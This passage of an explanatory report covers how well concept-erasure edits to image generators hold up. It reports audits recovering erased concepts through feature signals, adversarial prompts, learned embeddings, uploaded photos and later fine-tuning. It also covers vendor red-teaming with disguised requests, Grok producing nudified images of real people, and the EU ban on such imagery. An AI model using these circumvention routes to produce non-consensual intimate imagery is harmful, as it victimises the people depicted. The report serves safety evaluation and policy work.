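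They applied this to 13 concepts and six methods: ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, SPEED, MACE and the newer SDErasure. They left out 11 of the 78 combinations that had too few suitable pictures, often because the edit had not suppressed the concept well enough. The table gives the lowest and highest recovery rates among the remaining methods.

| Concept | Methods audited | Pictures in which the concept returned |
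|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 5 | 81% to 100% |
| Truck | 6 | 34% to 96% |
| Fire hydrant | 6 | 18% to 100% |
| Cat | 6 | 10% to 81% |
| Nudity | 5 | 48% to 77% |
| Seurat | 5 | 55% to 94% |
| Van Gogh | 3 | 0% to 15% |
| Kirchner | 5 | 0% to 15% |
| Monet | 6 | 0% |
| Stormtrooper | 4 | 31% to 78% |
| Spider-Man | 5 | 3% to 55% |
| ASICS logo | 5 | 0% to 27% |
| Pikachu | 6 | 0% to 25% |

For nudity, a signal of the same size made from random features succeeded at most 6% of the time, so disturbing the model arbitrarily doesn't explain the effect. ESD-u had the lowest rates for nudity, cats and fire hydrants, which fits its better results in the search by Lu and colleagues.

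The main caveat is that the signal itself contains information about the concept. Shi and colleagues found that it could produce the target even when the prompt didn't mention it. If a cat reappears, then, the edited model can still turn a "cat" signal into a picture of a cat, but it may not be able to produce that signal on its own. Shi and colleagues leave three explanations open: the edit weakened the concept, the edit blocked one route to it, or the model assembled the cat largely from what the researchers supplied.

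The low rates for styles don't prove that the styles were removed either. When the researchers used a broader signal from the original model instead of a few selected features, the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner came back. The detector was also strict about Monet's style, recognising it in only 47% of the original model's own pictures.

The figures are also less reliable than they seem. Those for nudity come from 17 to 26 test pictures per method and from the better of two settings. The other setting gave 8% to 55%. Because test results had influenced some design choices, Shi and colleagues ran a new test with everything fixed in advance. Cats returned in 7 of 48 pictures (15%) after UCE, compared with none when random features were used. The earlier rate for cats after UCE was 76%. In a new test on FLUX, a dog breed returned in 11 of 48 pictures, compared with 8 of 48, a difference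 that could easily be chance.

The detectors can also mistake a fragment for the whole, such as cat fur for a cat. Three people checked a sample of pictures generated after UCE was used to erase cats. They found a recognisable cat in the scene the prompt described in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 with random features. The effect is therefore real in at least that case, but how often it occurs is much less certain than it appears from the large table.

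### Inputs other than text

Many image programs accept more than a typed prompt. Users can have a program learn an embedding for their own dog from photographs, or upload a picture and ask for a changed version. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested ESD, UCE and Receler with both kinds of input on ten everyday classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks. The researchers used an object detector to count how often the erased class appeared. They had access to the edited weights in only some of the tests.

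| Input | Access to edited weights | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | No | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | No | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding | No | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding | Yes | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Existing picture, empty prompt | No | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Existing picture, empty prompt | Yes | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

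Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts, withstood new ones almost perfectly. It also resisted learned embeddings, but only when the researchers lacked the model's weights, and it gave very little protection against images. *VisualErase* draws a similar lesson from other research, arguing that even robust methods concentrate on text and that a method must also suppress the visual routes to a concept.

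Weng and colleagues conclude that the methods break the link between text and picture without fully erasing the concept. The results for learned embeddings support this. The results for existing pictures are weaker evidence, because the starting picture already contains the airplane. A program that can reconstruct almost any picture would reconstruct an airplane even if it had never learned to draw one. For a service that edits uploaded photographs, it hardly matters whether the concept is erased or only hidden, since the airplane appears in the result either way.

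Weng and colleagues also propose a remedy called IRECE. Partway through generation, it uses attention maps to find the regions that match the target and replaces them with fresh noise, so the edited model has to redraw them. With existing pictures and access to the weights, this lowered the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. Because IRECE runs during generation, it helps only where a company controls the software.

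### Three standards of robustness

A developer who only wants to prevent accidental outputs can accept a hidden concept. Their users type ordinary prompts and aren't looking for the target, so the developer should judge a method by how often the target appears under those prompts and how much the method harms other outputs. UCE does well by that standard in the tests by Lu and colleagues, and it beats STEREO overall because it leaves far more of the model intact. But a developer still has to check each concept. When Shi and colleagues screened Van Gogh for SAE-Audit, too much of the style remained in 154 of 200 cases after SPEED and in 52 after UCE. For nudity, the count was 1 in 200 after MACE and 85 after SDErasure.

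An edit has to meet a higher standard against determined users of a closed service, because they can reword a request many times. The most relevant results are those for adversarial prompts, and those for pictures if the service accepts uploads. Tests that require the weights overstate what these users can do. The company can also combine the edit with an output filter, so even an imperfect edit can be useful. Suppose an edited model produces the target in 14.8% of attempts, as Receler did with adversarial prompts. A user would need about 19 attempts for a 95% chance of success. If a filter caught nine in ten of those pictures, independently of the edit's own failures, the user would need about 200 attempts, and the company would have a good chance of noticing that many suspicious requests. The failures probably overlap, so the real number would be lower.

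People who hold the weights can run any test for as long as they like, and nobody can suspend their account. Only removing the concept would stop them from recovering it, but no experiment can establish that it is gone, because a different test might still recover it. For example, the search failed to recover the target concept from STEREO, but STEREO then produced it in 21% of the pictures that the original model had begun.

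Owners can also change the model. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that later fine-tuning can restore erased concepts, even when its purpose has nothing to do with them. This contradicts the promise in the 2023 ESD paper that erasure would make weights safe to distribute. The tests by Lu and colleagues, who include Rohit Gandikota and David Bau from the ESD paper, also count against that promise. Erasure still means that people who never try to get around it will see the target less often.

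Li and colleagues developed an edit that lasts better through ordinary fine-tuning. It avoids changing the parts of the model that later training tends to preserve. They acknowledge that no existing edit to the weights, including theirs, comes with a general guarantee against someone who deliberately teaches the concept again. They recommend retesting a model after each adaptation, which the original developer cannot do for copies on other people's computers.

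## What do developers and lawmakers rely on?

Developers combine suppression inside the model with other safeguards. Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, says it fine-tunes its open models to suppress certain concepts, but it does not name a published erasure method. Since 2 December 2026, a European Union ban has required providers of image generators to have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against sexual images of real people and of children. Suppression in the weights can count towards that standard, but it is unlikely to be enough for a company that could also check prompts and images.

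### How Black Forest Labs protects its open models

OpenAI and Google run their main image models as closed services, while Black Forest Labs and Stability AI also publish weights.

Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 Kontext edits uploaded pictures as well as generating new ones. According to the model card republished by NVIDIA, *FLUX.1-Kontext-dev* (2025), the company filtered several categories of sexual material out of the training data, then used "multiple rounds of targeted fine-tuning" to inhibit "certain behaviors and concepts". It did this to stop users from generating CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), either from a prompt or by altering an innocent uploaded picture. Outside testers tried to get such images from 21 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development.

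The company took the same steps for a later model with 32 billion parameters. The card for that model, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, refers more directly to "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model". The testers worked with text alone, one uploaded picture, and several pictures to be combined.

Neither card explains what the fine-tuning teaches the model to draw instead. The procedure could resemble ESD, use anchor concepts, reward clean pictures or do something else, so test results for the published methods may not apply to it. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), an account of the company's safety tests, provides one clue. People who labelled the pictures recorded how the model had avoided an unsafe request, for example by ignoring the prompt, cropping the picture or obscuring part of it. A model that crops a picture to avoid showing nudity may well still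 be able to draw nudity.

The fine-tuning is one layer of several:

| Safeguard | What the company does | What happens once someone has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes sexual material and known CSAM before training | Stays in effect, but users can train the missing content back in |
| Fine-tuning | Suppresses certain concepts | Stays in the weights, but further training may undo it |
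| Filters | Checks prompts, uploaded pictures and outputs | Works only if the user keeps the filters |
| Licence | For FLUX.2 [dev], requires filters or manual review | Depends on users obeying it, though the company may check known deployers at random |
| Monitoring | Bans abusive users of its own service and sends takedown requests | Covers only misuse that the company can find |

The company released the two smallest versions of FLUX.2, called klein 4B, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't require filters. The only safeguards that every user of these models receives are therefore those in the data and the weights.

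The EU also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but these summaries can be vague. Black Forest Labs writes in its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) that it trained FLUX 3 on more than a billion images, including "safety-filtered" ones. It doesn't define the term there, so outsiders can't judge what the filter missed or how many harmless pictures it removed.

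### What the company's tests measured

Black Forest Labs hired Cinder, an outside firm, to test the FLUX.2 models with about 3,800 prompts. The testers asked openly for illegal pictures in some prompts. In others, they disguised the request with misspellings or indirect language, or assembled it from harmless parts. They also uploaded pictures and asked the models to undress people, make them look younger or combine several people in one scene. Human labellers judged the results.

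The company reports that its fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. The five released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models, including those from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The comparison with earlier checkpoints is better evidence that fine-tuning suppressed concepts in the weights, because competitors' models also differ in their training data. These tests are closer to real misuse than most academic ones, which rarely include uploaded photographs of people.

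But the company published its failure rates only relative to those of the worst model in the comparison, Hunyuan Image 3.0, and the absolute rates determine how many attempts a user would need to get an unsafe image. Suppose an early checkpoint complied with half of all unsafe requests. Reducing that rate by 77% would leave a failure rate of 11.5%, and a user would need 25 attempts for a 95% chance of success. Reducing it by 98% would leave a failure rate of 1%, and the user would need 299 attempts.

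The tests also did not measure whether the suppression survives further training. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this, but expects undoing its safeguards to take more expertise, data and computing power than with other models. That may be true, but Li and colleagues found that even fine-tuning for unrelated purposes can bring back erased concepts.

Black Forest Labs also advertises further training as one of the main uses of its model. Its October announcement, *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), introduces a base version built for fine-tuning, with tools for training LoRAs available from the first day. The model can generate pictures on graphics cards with only 8 gigabytes of memory. Developers who train it further for product photographs or a house style could unintentionally weaken a safeguard without noticing.

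### Fake nudes on Hugging Face

Many people use open models through websites that somebody else has set up. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, hosts such tools as "Spaces", which run in a web browser. *Unmoderated by Design*, a study published in July 2026 by the European non-profit AI Forensics, tested the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces. The researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and a single six-word prompt asking for the same pose and face, but topless. Seven of the nine models produced the requested image.

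One prompt isn't enough to rank the models or estimate how often each one fails. But the researchers didn't disguise the request, so the result shows that most of these popular tools lacked a working safeguard against the most obvious misuse.

The researchers also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces. Only 3% showed any sign of checking their outputs, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures, according to a letter from US Senator Margaret Hassan to Hugging Face (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). The audit suggests that a developer can't count on others to add filters. It doesn't measure how many people obey FLUX's licence, because it wasn't limited to Spaces that run that model.

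To find out what people ask for, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces, which collected requests without producing pictures. They received 1,081 requests within a week, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. About 790 (73%) were sexual. Of these, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and 95% of those people were women. About 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

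These visitors had chosen a free tool on a site with little moderation, and one person can submit many requests, so the shares probably don't apply to image editors in general. They are still a reasonable guide to what people ask of an open image editor. Users upload the victim's face, so erasing names from the model would not stop such requests, but suppressing nudity might.

Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some developers, but said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. AI Forensics responded in August with a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII. It checks tools, not individual requests, so it doesn't disprove the company's claim. But a host could use such a test to remove the worst tools, which would give developers a practical reason to suppress nudity in their models' weights.

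### Grok

A company with full control over its service can also fail to prevent abuse. According to Lawfare, in December 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began producing "nudified" pictures of real people that were far more explicit than those from the average accessible model. Users could, for example, upload a photograph and ask for a transparent bikini. They could also make the request in a public reply to the person they wanted to harass, who then received a notification with each new picture.

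Grok's operator handled every prompt and picture, so it could have blocked such requests without editing any weights. The case is therefore poor evidence that developers need concept erasure. A better technique doesn't help a company that doesn't want to restrict its product or doesn't consider the risk in time. The bikini requests also show the limits of targeting "nudity", because a picture can humiliate someone without exposing a body part that a detector looks for.

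### What the EU ban covers

In July 2026 the EU added two prohibitions to Article 5 of its AI Act, which lists banned practices. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains a prohibition on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, unless that person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The regulation's other prohibition covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as an earlier EU directive defines it, with an exception where national law allows a defence, for example for police investigations.

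A provider, meaning a company that puts an AI system on the market, may not offer a system intended to make such material. A general-purpose image generator is illegal only if it meets two conditions. The first is that its design, training or features make the banned material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". The second is that it lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent this outcome and correct observed or reported misuse. The law therefore doesn't require a model to be unable to draw a nude.

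Organisations that use an AI system, called deployers, break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making the banned material. The AI Act doesn't count people as deployers when they use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes a fake nude at home may be committing a crime under national law, but the ban mainly targets the companies that supply the tools.

The regulation's preamble narrows the NCII ban further. It excludes cartoonish pictures, nudes that don't show an identifiable person, and realistic pictures that are only partly nude and reveal no intimate parts. Some of the pictures that users requested from Grok would therefore fall outside the ban, such as those of a woman in an ordinary bikini, even if she never agreed to them. A transparent bikini could reveal intimate parts, so the exclusion might not apply.

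### Could suppression inside the model satisfy the ban?

The preamble's examples of suitable safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, content classifiers, filters and abuse detection. Concept erasure is not among them, but the list is open-ended, and editing a model to avoid nudity serves much the same purpose as refusal training.

How well the edit works matters more. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of banned material, even when someone tries to get around them in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. The preamble sets no acceptable failure rate.

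Editing the model would probably not be enough for a company that runs its own service. Farashah and colleagues' edit to Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, still let some adversarial prompts produce nudity. An output filter could catch many of the remaining pictures, so a provider without one would have trouble arguing that its safeguards matched the state of the art. The law firm Paul, Weiss also thinks the ban covers general-purpose generators. In *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, it advises their providers to prioritize measures such as filtering training data and classifying inputs and outputs.

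For open weights, much depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Deleting a filter hardly seems significant. But undoing an edit to the weights requires training the model again, and a provider could argue that it isn't responsible under the ban for what happens after that. If regulators agree, an edit to the weights might be legally adequate even if a skilled person can reverse it.

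Regulators could also reject the argument, since further training has become easy. Once one person has trained a LoRA that restores nudity, others can download it. Black Forest Labs mentions LoRAs intended to produce non-consensual intimate imagery and relies on sites such as Hugging Face and CivitAI to remove them. A regulator might reasonably decide that loading a downloaded LoRA is not a significant modification.

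It is also unclear when the ban covers published weights. The AI Act distinguishes an AI system from a model, which becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. The responsible provider could therefore be the operator of a Space rather than the company that trained the model. But the preamble mentions open-source releases in its discussion of how providers should correct misuse, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to exempt such releases. According to the preamble, corrections should only have to be reasonable given how the provider released the system. A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it could fix the next version.

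"Demonstrably" means that a provider needs evidence, which is hard to get when producing the test pictures is a crime. The preamble addresses this by naming both red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and evaluation of compliance with the ban as legitimate uses. However, the exception depends on a defence in national law, so a developer still has to check each country's rules before testing for CSAM.

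### Vague rules and lost pictures

The digital rights organisation EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the prohibitions and inserted them through the wrong process, although the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. The wording gives some support to the complaint about haste. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble also accepts ones that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A small developer can't tell from either phrase whether a model that fails once in a hundred attempts is legal.

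A law that prescribed a particular method or failure rate in 2023 might have relied on I2P scores, and many edited models can score well on I2P while remaining easy to circumvent. A standard tied to the state of the art becomes stricter as methods improve, and it lets regulators expect more from a large service than from a volunteer. Official guidance with worked examples could make that standard clearer without writing a particular technology into law.

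AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, took a middle position before the EU adopted the ban. It asked for reasonable safeguards with continuous monitoring and reporting, and for mandatory consent requests when a system depicts real people. It also warned lawmakers that overregulation could endanger open-source AI. These goals partly conflict, because the developer of an open model, unlike the operator of a service, cannot ask for consent or monitor users.

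The conflict makes over-blocking likely. The preamble leaves room for consensual nudes, medical pictures and nudes of no identifiable person, but a model has no information about consent. A cautious developer of open weights may therefore suppress all realistic nudity, even though the law doesn't require it. Edits often damage related concepts, so such a model could get worse at anatomical drawings or illustrations for breastfeeding leaflets and still not satisfy a regulator.

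Supporters of the ban can reply that people who want these pictures have alternatives, while a victim can't undo a fake nude. That is a good argument for suppressing explicit nudity in a general-purpose image editor that anyone can use on a photograph of a classmate. It is weaker for a specialised medical or artistic tool whose operator verifies its users. Because the ban's requirements depend on what is reasonable for each system, regulators can treat the two differently, but they will have to explain how.

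### American and British law

The main US federal law on nonconsensual intimate images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, regulates publication rather than model design. It makes publishing these images, including AI-generated ones, a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A developer can comply without suppressing anything in its model's weights. The law also relies largely on victims to find and report the images. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) found that platforms use inconsistent terms for this kind of abuse, which can make reporting harder.

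American guidance on model design is voluntary and gives authorities no power over companies that don't follow it. The best-known document is AI 100-4, a 2024 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report on synthetic content, which covers filters for training data, prompts and outputs. Guidance can still influence companies that want to follow it. Black Forest Labs, for example, says its safeguards incorporate best practices from NIST, Thorn and the British communications regulator Ofcom.

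Engadget reports that Britain has also taken steps to ban apps that "nudify" people. A ban on purpose-built apps is easier to apply than the EU's rule because it doesn't require judging the safeguards of a general-purpose model. But it would miss the tools that AI Forensics tested, which were ordinary image editors.
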